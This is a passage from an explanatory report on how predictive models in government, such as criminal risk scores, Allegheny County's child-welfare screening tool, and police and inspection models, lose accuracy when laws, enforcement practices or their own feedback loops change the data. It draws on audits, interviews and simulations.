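Arrest records, like restaurant citations, depend on both conduct and enforcement, so they can't show how much of the fall came from less offending. Actual arrests were 53% of the number the simpler model predicted. That could reflect a 47% fall in offending, a 47% fall in the chance that the police arrest an offender, or a fall of about 27% in both.

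Montana and colleagues favour a mixed explanation. They say an earlier analysis, *The Birth Lottery of History* (Neil and Sampson, 2021), found that changes in crime and in policing contributed about equally to the difference between the cohorts. According to the Harvard Gazette (2026), the youngest participants were also less likely than the oldest to use a firearm or witness gun violence. A change in police practice wouldn't directly produce that difference, so it is good evidence that behaviour improved, at least where guns were involved.

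Sampson writes in Next Big Idea Club's *What We Get Wrong About Crime, Character, and Responsibility* that Chicago's drug arrests fell by about 90% between the mid-1990s and 2021, and its arrests for public disorder fell by nearly 100%. Montana and colleagues repeated their analysis without drug arrests and got almost the same results, so the decline in drug enforcement can't be the main cause. But they still included disorder arrests, which also depend on police priorities.

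A court, like a health department, should know which explanation is right before deciding whether to refit an old score. If the police became less active, refitting the score to recent arrests would make people look safer than they are.

A single citywide answer may also be wrong for particular groups, because the relation between arrests and offending varies with a person's characteristics. Zilka, Fogliato and colleagues (2023) point out this variation and propose estimating unrecorded offending to measure how much the variation distorts a risk score and the tests of its accuracy.

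Sampson (2026) repeated the case against old risk scores in *Criminal Risk Assessment and the Character Trap*, a Vital City essay for a general audience, and again reported overprediction of more than 50%. The essay draws on the same Chicago participants, so it doesn't add an independent test in another city or with a tool in use.

The direction of the error could also change. Montana and colleagues say many of the downward trends in arrests have since stopped or reversed. A model fitted to the years with the fewest arrests might therefore underpredict arrests today.

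### Allegheny County's hotline

In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child protection hotline staff decide which allegations to investigate. Since August 2016, they have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each referral from 1 to 20 based on county records about the family. The first version predicted whether a court would remove the child from home within two years, and whether someone would refer the child to the hotline again in that time.

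Pennsylvania changed its law on reporting child abuse before the tool was introduced. After the football coach Jerry Sandusky was convicted of sexually abusing children, the state passed about two dozen measures, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *In Pa huge increase in child abuse cases* (2016). They included amendments that took effect on 31 December 2014, according to *The Amended Child Protective Services Law* (Behun, Owens and Cerrito, 2015). The Pennsylvania Department of Human Services says the amendments required more professions to report suspected abuse and widened the range of people who could count as perpetrators.

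Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (2024) reports that the developers built the first version from nearly 77,000 referrals made between 2010 and 2014. These referrals came before the new law took effect, but the developers followed each child for two years, so some of the outcomes came after. For a child referred in early 2014, more than half of the follow-up period fell under the new law. A second referral became more likely once more people had a duty to report, so the training data mixed outcomes from two sets of reporting rules.

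Reports of suspected abuse in Pennsylvania rose from 29,516 in 2014 to 42,023 in 2015 and 47,485 in 2017, according to the state's Department of Human Services, which attributed the increases to the amendments. CBS News reported that Allegheny County's rate rose from 11.68 reports per 1,000 children in 2015 to 13.43 in 2016.

The tool mostly helps staff screen a different kind of report, though. Pennsylvania separates allegations of abuse or severe neglect, called CPS reports, from less serious concerns, called GPS reports. Staff must investigate every CPS report, so a score can affect their decision whether to investigate only on GPS reports. *Developing Predictive Models to Support Child Maltreatment Hotline Screening Decisions* (Vaithianathan, Putnam-Hornstein and colleagues, 2017) gives the CPS share of the county's reports in 2015 as 17%. The state figures above count CPS reports, and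 the state began collecting GPS reports only in 2015, according to Pennsylvania Partnerships for Children's *The State of Child Welfare* (2017). The state's statistics therefore can't show how the law affected the referrals that the tool helps to screen.

The law could have lowered or raised the average risk of those referrals. If a wider definition moved some serious allegations from GPS to CPS, the remaining GPS cases would be milder. If teachers and counsellors began reporting every doubtful case, GPS referrals would increase and their average risk would fall. But a new duty to report might also bring in serious cases that professionals used to keep to themselves. *Racial Disproportionality in Allegheny County's Child Welfare System* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2017) reports 4,528 referrals from schools and day-care centres in 2015, the largest source, and 3,214 from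 mental health providers. A change in what these professionals report could therefore noticeably alter the mix of referrals.

It is hard to tell whether extra reporting of abuse finds extra harm. ProPublica and NBC News found that 72% more children were reported as possible victims from 2015 to 2019 than in the previous five years. Agencies dismissed the allegations for roughly nine in ten of the children reported from 2015 to 2019. Yet judging by the state's own figures, agencies substantiated about one report in ten in both 2014 and 2017. The additional reports might have been about as well founded as the old ones, or they might have been weaker but easier to substantiate under the broader legal definition.

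### The later version and the developers' replies

The county replaced the first version in November 2018. According to *Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (Vaithianathan, Kulick and colleagues, 2019), the new version predicts only removal from home. The developers dropped the prediction of another referral because a high chance of one could reflect a custody dispute with frequent calls about the same issue, and because racial disproportion was greatest at the referral stage. The change also removed the part of the model most directly exposed to the reporting law, although the developers do not give that as a reason.

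The developers also had to deal with a feature shift. The county's public benefits data no longer matched the data behind the first model, so they removed it. Definitions of behavioural health diagnoses had also changed, and the developers had no information for converting the old categories to the new ones. They kept only broad facts, such as whether a person had ever used a behavioural health service and how recently. This keeps a column whose meaning has changed out of the model, but it also loses whatever the detailed diagnoses could have predicted.

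The developers of the 2018 version still used old referrals, from April 2010 to July 2014, with outcomes up to July 2016. Of 82,211 records, they fitted and tested the model on the 45,801 for children whose cases the county had investigated. The new model had an AUC of 0.76. The 0.77 to 0.78 reported for the first version was too high because siblings could appear in both the training and the test data. An AUC measured on data from the same years as the training data cannot show whether a law that took effect later made the model's predictions worse.

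The developers knew that the law might matter. Their 2017 report has a section headed "Concerns over Policy Changes in 2015", with a table of average maximum scores by year. Such a table can show whether the predicted risk of referred families has risen or fallen, but not whether families with a given score have become more or less likely to have a child placed in foster care, because the scores depend only on the features.

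The developers also answer the broader objection that the tool predicts what the agency does rather than what happens to children. They linked referrals to records from the hospital that most of the county's children use. In the tool's second version, the odds of a later hospital visit were higher for children in the high-risk group than for others, by a factor of 1.73 for any injury and 1.46 for an abusive injury. As a check, the developers also looked at cancer, which a model of abuse shouldn't predict, and found no strong link.

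This evidence is useful because hospitals record injuries whether or not the county investigates. But the cancer check worked less well for non-black children. Their odds ratio was 1.68 for cancer and 1.60 for abusive injury, so some of the association between scores and injuries may reflect differences in health or hospital use. The developers also reused the hospital data from their first validation, so the test doesn't show whether the scores still tracked injuries after the reporting law changed.

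Training on recent cases would create another problem, because the county now uses the score to decide which referrals to investigate. Under the rules for the second version, staff investigate any referral with a score above 17 and a child aged 16 or under, unless a supervisor gives written reasons not to. These rules cover 24% of referrals. If investigations lead to more removals, training on these cases would create a feedback loop.

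But the developers could have checked the model on referrals from January 2015 to July 2016, which came after the new law and before the tool. Two years of outcomes for all of these referrals would have been available by the end of July 2018, a few months before the second version replaced the first. If these children were removed less often than children with the same scores in the training data, the first version was overstating their risk.

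### What else could explain the difference

Even that check would not have proved that the law was responsible. If parental drug use had worsened in the same months, more children might have needed foster care, which could have hidden a fall in risk caused by milder referrals. Before the tool launched, staff had to visit any family with a child aged 6 or younger before dismissing a GPS report. After the launch, visits were generally required for children aged 3 or younger, and in some other cases. Comparing investigations before and after August 2016 would therefore mix the effect of the score with that of the new visiting rule.

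The New York summons study avoided much of this difficulty because police officers switched to the new form on different dates. Most switched between May and July, when people miss court most often, so comparing all summonses from early spring with all those from early summer could have made the new form look useless. The study instead compared summonses issued around the date each officer switched and adjusted for the season, so it could separate the form's effect from the season's.

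The Chicago study has no such staggered change. Its younger participants reached adulthood in later years than the older ones, so birth cohort and calendar year changed together. If arrests fell because of how the younger generation grew up, an old model would overpredict mainly for people born in the 1990s. If policing or crime changed for everyone at once, the model would also overpredict for a 40-year-old scored in 2018. The study compared arrests only up to age 24, so it leaves open whether the model would overpredict for the many older people whom courts score.

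## What public-sector modellers and auditors report

Most of the evidence about Chicago's restaurants, England's schools and Allegheny County's hotline comes from documents the agencies chose to publish. The people who run government models also see failures that never get written up. Veale and colleagues sought out such people in late 2016, and several described how a change in a service had disrupted a model.

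### How the interviews worked

Finding people to interview was difficult because there was no reliable central list of projects. Some central agencies shared registers, but these were a poor guide to what was going on. Veale and colleagues therefore collected names from news databases, official documents, freedom of information requests and direct inquiries, and interviewees suggested colleagues. The 27 people who agreed to talk worked on tax, policing, justice, child protection, emergency response and interior security. To protect the interviewees, the researchers don't name the five countries, but they say that the United States was not one of them.

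One interviewer spoke to each person once, for 40 to 60 minutes, and made no recordings. Public bodies often forbid recording staff who are not official spokespeople, and people who fear a hostile news story are less frank when recorded. The interviewer took detailed notes instead, typed them up the same day and later destroyed the handwritten originals. The study's quotations come from these notes, so nobody can check them against a recording.

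The interviewer had no fixed script but often asked whether anything "surprising or unexpected" had happened, for instance with a model in use. This question works well for collecting examples of failure, but the answers are a poor guide to how common failures are. People are more likely to mention a model that went wrong in an odd or embarrassing way than one that got slightly worse every year, and they can't mention failures they never noticed. The sample was also ad hoc, so the study can show that certain things happen in government but not how often.

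### Four accounts of changing data

The modeller whose trafficking model learned to find car washes worked in a regional police department. Veale and colleagues add in a footnote that modern slavery is a known problem in the car-wash industry, so the cases behind the predictions may well have been genuine. In that case, the model's failure would have been to miss trafficking in other kinds of business.

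Suppose, using invented figures, that there is trafficking at 2% of car washes and 1% of nail bars. Officers investigate half the car washes but only one nail bar in a hundred, and the database treats every business without a finding as clean. The recorded rates are then 1% for car washes and 0.01% for nail bars. A model fitted to these records would rate car washes as 100 times as risky as nail bars, when they are only twice as risky. The modeller said this kind of problem was hard to explain to people higher up.

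The same modeller had built a model to predict when the force would need the most staff for missing-person cases. One woman called the police whenever her child was out after 10 p.m., and about half an hour later everything usually turned out to be fine. In the records, it looked as though children always went missing at ten. The modeller removed her calls by hand. (Two of the clearest accounts of misleading records in the study thus come from one person in one department.)

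The justice ministry modeller's account of how new sentencing rules alter the prison population is much less detailed. The study doesn't name a law, give a date or quantify any loss of accuracy. Such rules could damage a model's accuracy by changing more than the mix of prisoners. Suppose a model uses the number of past prison sentences but not the type of offence, and a new law sends people to prison for offences that used to be punished with a fine. The prisoners with no previous prison sentence would then include many people who would once have been fined, and their chance of reoffending may be quite different from that of the others. If so, the new law causes a concept shift as well as a covariate shift for that model.

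The third account comes from the head of a project that predicted where crime would occur in a large city. In the first four weeks of its trial, the chance that a prediction was correct "just tanked". The project head said this was because the predictions for the riskiest places had been right, but sending police there had moved and scattered the crime. The team decided to re-evaluate the model every two or three weeks and add variables, including which police had been deployed and what they had done. The model began to recover with the third update.

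The project head said the model still predicted typical patterns well for crime that the police had not responded to. This supports the explanation, because if crime had changed across the city, those predictions should have failed too. But Veale and colleagues could not tell whether offenders were reacting to the patrols or the police had dealt with the easiest cases first. The cause of the recovery is also uncertain, since newer crime data might have helped even without the patrol data. The team could have separated the effects of the two kinds of data by updating a second copy of the model without the patrol data, but the account includes no such comparison and no accuracy figures.

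A new model at a tax agency changed the service by flagging deductions for refusal, in line with the law, that the agency had often allowed by mistake in previous years. Many taxpayers called to complain, and the agency had to build a tool that gave call-centre staff an explanation for each client. Veale and colleagues were not sure whether the system used machine learning or fixed rules, but the effect on the records would be the same. A model trained on the old returns would repeat the agency's mistake. In any other model that used last year's refused deductions as a feature, the number of refusals would rise sharply, although taxpayers were claiming the same things as before.

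Auditors' incentives could also change tax data. Some auditors receive predictions of fraud and then produce the findings used to train the next model. An interviewee worried that an auditor who had found a first sign of fraud might wait for it to grow before acting. The fraud would then enter the database later and as a larger sum. The interviewee did not report that any auditor had done this.

### Why modellers find out late

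The intelligence officer who sent investigators to car washes had no reason to think about a model. Veale and colleagues explain that the people who collect data often don't know that anyone is modelling it, especially if the model is a quiet pilot or belongs to another part of the organisation. Modellers, in turn, depend on patrol officers and auditors they may never meet. The problem grows as more models use the same files. If six modelling teams each use data from ten inspection offices, 60 pairs of people would have to keep one another informed.

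Often nobody announces a change. Inspectors may gradually become more lenient without anyone deciding that they should, and managers may not notice because their reports show only part of the work. Staff turnover makes this worse, because only one person may know how the data are produced. A manager called one police modeller "the single point of failure for the entire force".

Managers can also miss a model's decline if they watch only its accuracy. The police modeller with the car-wash problem was also working on a model that predicted road accidents from 40 million records, very few of which involved a crash. It looked almost 100% accurate to senior managers, but only 20% of the accidents it predicted happened. For example, if a million cases include 1,000 crashes, and a model predicts 1,000 crashes but is right about only 200, it makes 1,600 errors and is 99.84% accurate. If the data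 then changes so that the model still predicts 1,000 crashes but is right about only 100, its accuracy falls only to 99.82%.

Veale and colleagues consider two remedies, the first of which is better communication. Modellers would have to explain to inspectors, auditors and officers which changes matter to a model. That is hard because the relevant changes may be statistical, and the explanation has to be something that people can recognise and act on in their ordinary work. A list of possible causes of change would help them start. *Changing Data Sources in the Age of Machine Learning for Official Statistics* (2023) offers one for statistical offices, which also depend on data that other bodies collect. It includes technical causes as well as changes in ownership, regulation and public perception.

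Communication is easier when a model has few inputs. One contractor cut the variables in a risk score for knife crime among gang members from 18,000 to eight, mainly so that the police could see how the score worked. Modellers can find out who records eight variables and ask those people about their plans, which nobody could do for 18,000.

In a national policing project, local intelligence officers routinely reviewed the places where its maps predicted a lot of crime and added information that the model lacked. For example, a building might no longer be at high risk of burglary because the local government had had all its locks changed. This corrects the map that patrols will use, but the model will presumably mark the same building as risky next time unless someone also adds the new locks to the data.

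The second remedy is to expect communication to fail and use software to monitor the data for changes. Veale and colleagues call this difficult in theory and harder in practice. Reviews of the field recommend using knowledge of the setting to decide which changes matter, but there were few well-tested ways to do this.

Phone calls and monitoring software suit different changes. A new sentencing law is written down and has a start date, so a phone call can warn the modeller months before any data arrive. Inspectors' habits can change gradually without any announcement, and software may be the only way to notice. Even then, somebody has to ask why the data changed. In the car-wash case, software could have detected a sudden cluster of trafficking findings, but only the intelligence unit could have explained that it had started looking there.

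### What auditors ask about changing data

Modellers who report a failure may be reporting on their own work, whereas national audit offices, which check how governments spend public money, have more distance from it. The audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the UK jointly wrote a guide for government auditors, *Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms* (dated 24 November 2020 by the AI Standards Hub). According to the *White Paper on Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, a summary by Germany's Bundesrechnungshof, the guide draws on audits of ordinary software, pilot audits of machine learning and scientific findings. It comes with a tool that auditors can use to build a questionnaire for a particular case.

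*Auditing Machine Learning Algorithms*, a summary by Beckstrom, chief data scientist of the Norwegian audit office's innovation lab, suggests asking who will maintain a model once outside consultants have left. Auditors should also look for documents that explain how the agency will maintain the model in use, and for staff who understand it. These checks need no advanced statistics. They matter when data change, because if nobody at the agency understands the model, nobody there can tell whether a new inspection form will affect it.

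Beckstrom also warns against testing a model on the data used to build it, because the model will look better than it is and then do worse on new cases. An auditor could mistake this drop for the effect of a change in the service. A model fitted too closely to its training data does worse from its first day in use, whereas a change in the service should make a model worse from the date of the change. Testing on old cases kept out of the training data guards against too close a fit, but not against a later change in the service.

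In an article from about 2021, the UK's National Audit Office says that the people who develop a model are almost never the people who own it in the decision-making process. The owners may not tell the developers what they need. Public bodies also often rely on outside companies, and may take on a model without understanding how to maintain it. One of the tax analysts in the interviews expected a similar problem in a less wealthy European state. A large supplier was selling the state models trained in other countries, and the state seemed unprepared to pay for staff who could understand or change them.

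At that time the National Audit Office found few machine-learning models in the decisions it audited. It distinguished them from traditional algorithms, whose rules are written by people rather than learned from data. The distinction matters for audit findings about "algorithms" because a change in the law affects the two kinds differently.

### Nine Dutch algorithms

For *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Netherlands Court of Audit checked nine algorithms in use against a list of basic requirements, which it had drawn up in 2021 because the government had none. Three met all the requirements. The Court's *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022) lists them: one matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations, one checks whether benefit payments are in order, and one helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive.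 The Court deliberately looked for algorithms with a high impact or a high risk, so the failure rate can't be generalised to all Dutch government algorithms.

The housing-benefit algorithm, which failed because of weak IT controls, consists of automated rules based on legislation, according to a government letter published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament. The system that contains it calculates four kinds of benefit worth €15.8 billion a year for 5.7 million households. If parliament raises an income limit, a programmer has to change the corresponding number. The programmer may do this late or get it wrong, but the system can apply the new limit without the years of new cases that a model trained on past decisions needs.

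Some of the problems the Court found could let a change go unnoticed. The migration directorate and the National Office for Identity Data had outsourced developing and managing their algorithms without agreeing who was responsible for what. The identity office could not independently verify that its algorithm assessed the quality of passport photographs correctly. If the rules for these photographs changed, the office would have to rely on its supplier's assurance that the algorithm had been updated to match. The Court advised organisations to record their agreements with suppliers and to check continuously that suppliers complied.

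Six of the nine organisations did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. The Court worried mainly about lost or corrupted data. Weak access control also makes it harder to investigate a sudden change in the records, because someone may have edited them unnoticed.

The police algorithm, the Criminality Anticipation System (CAS), is most like the models in the interviews. It forecast where and when the risk of crime was high. The Court found that the police did not check it for bias, and called their response to the audit particularly worrying. In a written answer published by the Tweede Kamer (2022), the minister argued that CAS could reinforce any police bias only to a limited extent, because it relied on information that police actions did not determine. This argument is easier to accept for burglary, which victims usually report, than for drug dealing, which the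 police often discover only by looking for it. The answer lists both among the offences that CAS was meant to prevent.

Dutch police piloted CAS from 2015 and used it nationally from 2017. They stopped using it in December 2025, according to NL Times' *Dutch police discontinue controversial crime-predicting algorithm CAS*. They said that its operational value was unclear because it had never had clear goals or measurable criteria for success. There was therefore no agreed measure of whether its predictions had got worse during about eight years of national use. The police will keep the data, code and documents for five years and then destroy them, so it may be possible to test the old forecasts until about the end of 2030.

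The Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, and the Court found that civil servants then had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse. Fewer warnings probably meant fewer recorded cases of misuse, so anyone who later trained a model on data from that period would have to allow for the missing warnings.

### From nine algorithms to 433

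Two years later the Netherlands Court of Audit surveyed 70 government organisations for *Focus on AI in central government* (2024). The organisations reported 433 AI systems that they were using or had used, 167 of them still experimental. For many of the systems, the government did not know whether they worked as intended. The organisations had not weighed the opportunities against the risks for more than half of the systems. The Court also found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low-risk.

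Only 5% of the systems, or about 22, appeared in the government's public Algorithm Register. Veale and colleagues had found official lists unreliable in 2016, and the problem remained eight years later even in a country with a purpose-built register. These gaps make it harder to warn modellers about a rule change, because a ministry rewriting a regulation can't rely on the register to find every model that depends on the old wording.

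EUROSAI's *Parallel Audit on AI* (2026) suggests that the problem is widespread. Between May 2024 and December 2025, twelve members of EUROSAI, the association of European audit offices, compared their governments' preparations for AI. They found that monitoring and evaluation of government AI projects were "not consistently embedded". All the countries reported having an oversight body, but only about half had published guidelines. Every country reported a shortage of AI experts.

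When governments measured their projects, they often focused on efficiency and paid less attention to service quality or model performance. Efficiency figures are unlikely to reveal the failures described in the earlier sections, because a model that sends inspectors to the wrong restaurants can still produce its list in seconds, and the inspectors can still make as many visits per day. The twelve offices worked from a common set of more than 92 questions, but not every office could get an answer to every question, so the comparison is better for identifying common weaknesses than for ranking countries.

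### Refitting and the duty to monitor

Brand, Hoffmann and Van der Merwe (2025), in *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing of AI algorithms*, propose a fuller procedure for audit offices. They warn that a model can malfunction when nobody detects a concept shift, so developers should build in monitoring from the start and track how many predictions are right and how many cases the model misses. Auditors probably won't run these checks themselves, but they should confirm that the developers do. Under the procedure, people also check some of the model's output by hand.

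Brand and colleagues recommend periodically refitting a model that has drifted to the most recent data, perhaps giving recent cases more weight. In an extreme case such as the COVID-19 pandemic, developers may have to rebuild the model. But refitting can make matters worse if inspectors have merely become less strict, as in the earlier example of the department that kept its old threshold. An auditor who sees that a model has been refitted regularly should therefore ask whether anyone found out why the data had changed.

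Brand and colleagues also describe how users' confirmations of a model's output can help the model learn when added to its training data. An inspection service should be more careful with this, because inspectors can confirm predictions only at the places they visit, and the model may have chosen those places, which can create a feedback loop.

Language models need other checks. Brand and colleagues list measures including perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts a sequence of words, and BLEU and ROUGE, which score generated text, usually by comparing it with a reference answer. None of these is good at catching a rule change. Suppose a government chatbot answers a question about housing benefit in 20 words, one of which is last year's income limit. The answer is fluent and shares 19 of its 20 words with the correct one. If nobody has updated the reference answer, the chatbot's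 answer will get a perfect score. A direct test would be to ask the chatbot for the new limit on the day it takes effect.

The twelve audit offices found that most of their countries were developing language technology in their own languages, but mainly with outside suppliers or in mixed arrangements. They recommended that governments make clear who is responsible for maintenance, monitoring and updates. For a benefits chatbot built by a supplier, the contract would have to specify who tells the supplier about a new income limit and how quickly the supplier must update the chatbot.

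The EU's AI Act will turn some of this advice into law. Brand and colleagues note that a high-risk system must pass a conformity assessment before it goes on the market or into operation. An assessment at that point can't account for every later change in a benefit rule or an inspection form, so the Act's duties to monitor systems in use matter more for the failures described here. But a law that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, July 2026). The countries in the EUROSAI audit expected the Act to be demanding to implement and worried about their capacity.

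## Simulations of models that choose whom to inspect

A service also changes when it starts using a model to decide where to send its staff. The model's predictions then influence which cases get recorded, and analysts retrain the model on those records. Several of the services described so far could have started such a feedback loop, but nobody could measure its effect because the true rate of crime or violations was unknown. In a simulation, researchers set the true rate themselves, so they can measure how far the model's predictions differ from it.

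### Two districts and an urn

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) simplifies the problem to one police officer and two districts, A and B. Each day the officer visits one district, picked at random in proportion to past discoveries. If the records hold 30 crimes from A and 10 from B, the officer has a 75% chance of visiting A. The chance of discovering a crime equals the visited district's true crime rate, and the officer records any discovery. The officer learns nothing about the other district that day.

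Mathematicians call this process a Pólya urn. The urn holds red balls for district A and black balls for district B. The colour of the ball drawn determines which district the officer patrols, and the ball is then returned to the urn. If the officer discovers a crime, another ball of the same colour is added. Ensign and colleagues want each district's share of patrols to match its share of crime.

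Suppose both districts have the same crime rate, so each should get half of the patrols. In the urn, the long-run split depends partly on chance. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely, so there is a 20% chance that one district ends up with more than 90% of the patrols. If it starts with 100 balls of each colour, the split will almost certainly be between 40:60 and 60:40.

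If the rates differ, even if they are 10% in A and 11% in B, the urn eventually sends every patrol to the district with more crime. More balls of one colour bring more patrols to that district, and more patrols add more balls, so both colours compound, but B's compounds slightly faster. Whenever A's balls double, B's multiply by about 2.14, so B's share keeps rising.

The runaway is certain in the long run but can be extremely slow. With rates of 10% in district A and 11% in district B, starting from ten balls of each colour and ignoring chance, it takes about 21,000 patrols, or 58 years of daily visits, before B gets 61% of them. With rates of 10% and 30%, B passes 75%, the share proportional to its rate, within a year and keeps climbing. A department should therefore worry more about large differences between districts than the example with 10% and 11% suggests.

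Residents also report crimes, regardless of where the officer is. Ensign and colleagues find that these reports weaken the loop but don't remove it. If reported and discovered crimes count equally and both follow the true rates, their formula gives B about 82% of the patrols in the 10-and-30 case, instead of the correct 75%. In the 10-and-11 case, the error is only about one percentage point.

Their correction discards some of the discoveries. When the officer discovers a crime, the program draws a second ball and records the crime only if the two colours differ. Suppose the officer has gone to A on 9,000 days and to B on 1,000, with true rates of 10% and 11%. The officer discovers about 900 crimes in A and 110 in B. The program keeps a tenth of those in A and nine-tenths of those in B, which leaves 90 and 99, matching the true ratio of 10 to 11.

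An analyst could instead keep every discovery and weight it in inverse proportion to the chance of a patrol. Survey statisticians use the same idea, the Horvitz-Thompson estimator, when some people are more likely than others to be sampled. Reported crimes don't need this weighting because they don't depend on patrols. Neither version helps with a district that the officer never visits.

### Drug crime in Oakland

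Ensign and colleagues built on Lum and Isaac's (2016) simulation of police in Oakland, California, using the commercial system PredPol to look for drug crime. In PredPol, each recorded incident raises the predicted crime rate in its area, and the effect then fades. The system uses no data about residents. Lum and Isaac trained it on Oakland's crime records and compared its predictions with drug use in a synthetic population based on public health data. When they added the crimes found by simulated patrols to the system's data, its predictions moved far from the estimated drug use, and it kept sending police to the same neighbourhoods.

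The initial records were a poor guide to drug use. Ensign and colleagues used the area with the most recorded incidents, 609, and a randomly chosen area with 7. The first had 87 times as many records, but its estimated drug use was only about 1.6 times as high (3.69 incidents a day against 2.36). Based on those estimates, it should get 61% of the patrols that the two areas share. When the urn model counted only discovered crimes, it eventually allocated all the patrols to that area.

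In these runs, each ball had a 1% chance of disappearing every day, to imitate PredPol's limited memory. This speeds up the runaway because recent discoveries then make up more of the urn. Adding reported crimes brought the result closer to the right share, with the formula giving about 66%. With the correction, the urn settled around 61%.

Ensign and colleagues then ran 300 simulations of a year of PredPol itself, retraining it each day on the previous 180 days of incidents. Without the correction, the predicted shares varied widely from run to run and did not settle at the right level. When they filtered the discoveries before the software received them, the shares were still noisy but fluctuated around the right level. A police force could apply this filter without knowing how a supplier's software works, provided it knows how likely each patrol was.

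### When repeated retraining settles down

In the urn model, patrols change the crime records but not the amount of crime. *Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) studies a broader class of loops in which a model may also change what people do. The paper writes θ for the model's parameters, such as the coefficients of a logistic regression, and D(θ) for the distribution of data that results from using that model. Analysts deploy a model, collect the data that follow, refit the model to those data and deploy it again. A model is *performatively stable* if refitting it to the data that follow its deployment gives the same model.

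Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated refitting converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ / β

The three constants have these meanings:

- ε, the sensitivity, is how far the data can move when the model's parameters move by one unit. The distance between two distributions is the least work it would take to turn one into the other if both were heaps of earth.
- γ is how sharply the model's error curves upwards around the best parameters. A large γ means that the data hold the parameters firmly in place.
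- β is how fast the slope of the error can change when the parameters or the data change. A large β means that a small change in the data can pull the parameters a long way.

Each round of refitting multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, each round at least halves the distance.

Suppose a model consists of a single number, the predicted share of premises in breach, and a higher prediction leads to more visits. Owners respond to the visits, so the actual share is 40% minus half the prediction. A prediction of 40% lowers the actual share to 20%. When analysts refit the model to 20%, visits fall and the share rises to 30%. Further refits give 25% and 27.5%, and the sequence settles at about 26.7%. If the model minimizes squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition for convergence is that ε is below 1, and in this example it is 0.5.

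If owners respond more strongly, so that the actual share is 60% minus 1.2 times the prediction, the swings keep growing. Starting from a prediction of 30%, successive shares are 24%, 31.2%, 22.6% and 32.9%. A fixed cut-off can also prevent predictions from settling. If owners comply when their predicted risk is at least 50%, because they expect a visit, and break the rules when it is lower, retraining alternates between high and low predictions forever.

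Meeting the condition guarantees the theorem's result, but a service that doesn't meet it may still get that result. However, Perdomo and colleagues construct an example of failure for each assumption they drop. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) finds the same threshold for gradient descent, which adjusts a model in small steps, and a recent survey, *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), restates the theorem with the same conditions. A service wouldn't normally know its own ε, and could learn it only by using different models and seeing how the data changed.

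*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the largest error of any model, when each is judged on the data it produces. If ε is small enough relative to γ, the stable model must be close to the most accurate one. Even the most accurate model may not be what a department wants. In the first example above, the stable prediction of 26.7% is correct, so 26.7% of premises are in breach, but the mistaken prediction of 40% left only 20% in breach.

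The theorem also assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. A new food code or a training course for inspectors partway through the process breaks this assumption, because the data then change for reasons unrelated to the model.

*When Predictions Shape Reality*, a review of 84 works on performative prediction, distinguishes shifts that a model causes from shifts that have other causes. It also describes several kinds of feedback loop that can occur together. In food inspection, a model can influence which premises supply its training data, a visit can change a kitchen's practices, and the inspection result can become a feature in the next prediction. Some loops confirm a prediction and others cancel it. If citations fall after a high-risk score, an analyst can't tell from the records alone whether the score was wrong or the visit worked.

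This can happen without a change in the population. In *Fair When Trained, Unfair When Deployed*, Mishler and Dalmasso (2022) simulate loan applicants who stay the same while lenders begin to use a model. Without a loan, 30% of low-income applicants become homeowners, and a loan raises this to about 81%. If lenders increase their approval rate for this group from 30% to 90%, the share who become homeowners rises from 45% to 76%. Deploying the model has therefore caused a concept shift. Mishler and Dalmasso recommend predicting what would happen without the loan, because that does not change when lenders change whom they approve.

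### A simulated inspectorate

*Creating a bias in inspection data* (Sedee, 2019), a Delft master's thesis supervised partly by staff of the Dutch food safety authority, simulates companies as well as inspectors. The companies decide whether to break the rules, and a monitoring organisation decides where to send its staff. Sedee ran combinations of inspection policies under a wide range of future conditions, varying factors such as the number of companies, the number of inspectors and the incentive to cheat.

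Using data to choose inspections made them more efficient, especially in large sectors where many companies broke the rules. The gains rose fairly steadily with the share of inspections chosen this way. The harm to data quality was small at first but increased steeply beyond a certain point or range. An organisation can therefore keep most of the benefit while choosing some inspections at random. Sedee concludes that it should hardly consider choosing inspections by data without also making random ones.

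Combining data-driven selection with fewer inspections was particularly damaging, which is a problem because organisations often buy a model to save staff time. The simulated organisations also overestimated compliance more often than they underestimated it. In the earlier café example, by contrast, targeted visits made premises look worse than they were. One possible reason for the difference is that the companies in Sedee's simulations can react. Those that expect a visit may start complying, while others start breaking rules unseen.

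### Random checks at the border

Henderson and colleagues point out that an agency can miss a new tax shelter if it relies only on old records. But gathering too much new information wastes staff time. Computer scientists call using inspections to act on what old records show *exploitation*, and using them to gather new information *exploration*. Customs is a good place to study the choice between the two because importers, goods and frauds change all the time.

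Always checking the most suspicious cases can prevent a model from ever learning the true risks, as *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) shows for insurance claims. One alternative in the paper is a weighted lottery, in which a claim with a predicted fraud risk of 10% is ten times as likely to be investigated as one with a risk of 1%. Investigators still spend most of their effort on suspicious claims, but a claim that looks innocent can also be selected.

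Kim and colleagues studied how to divide customs checks between the two purposes, in a paper that the IBS Data Science Group lists as *Active Learning for Human-in-the-loop Customs Inspection*. In work from the same group, Mai, Hoang and colleagues (2021) wanted to let the share of exploratory checks vary. *Customs Fraud Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift* reports that earlier research had found a fixed share of random checks helpful in the long run, although it meant missing some known frauds.

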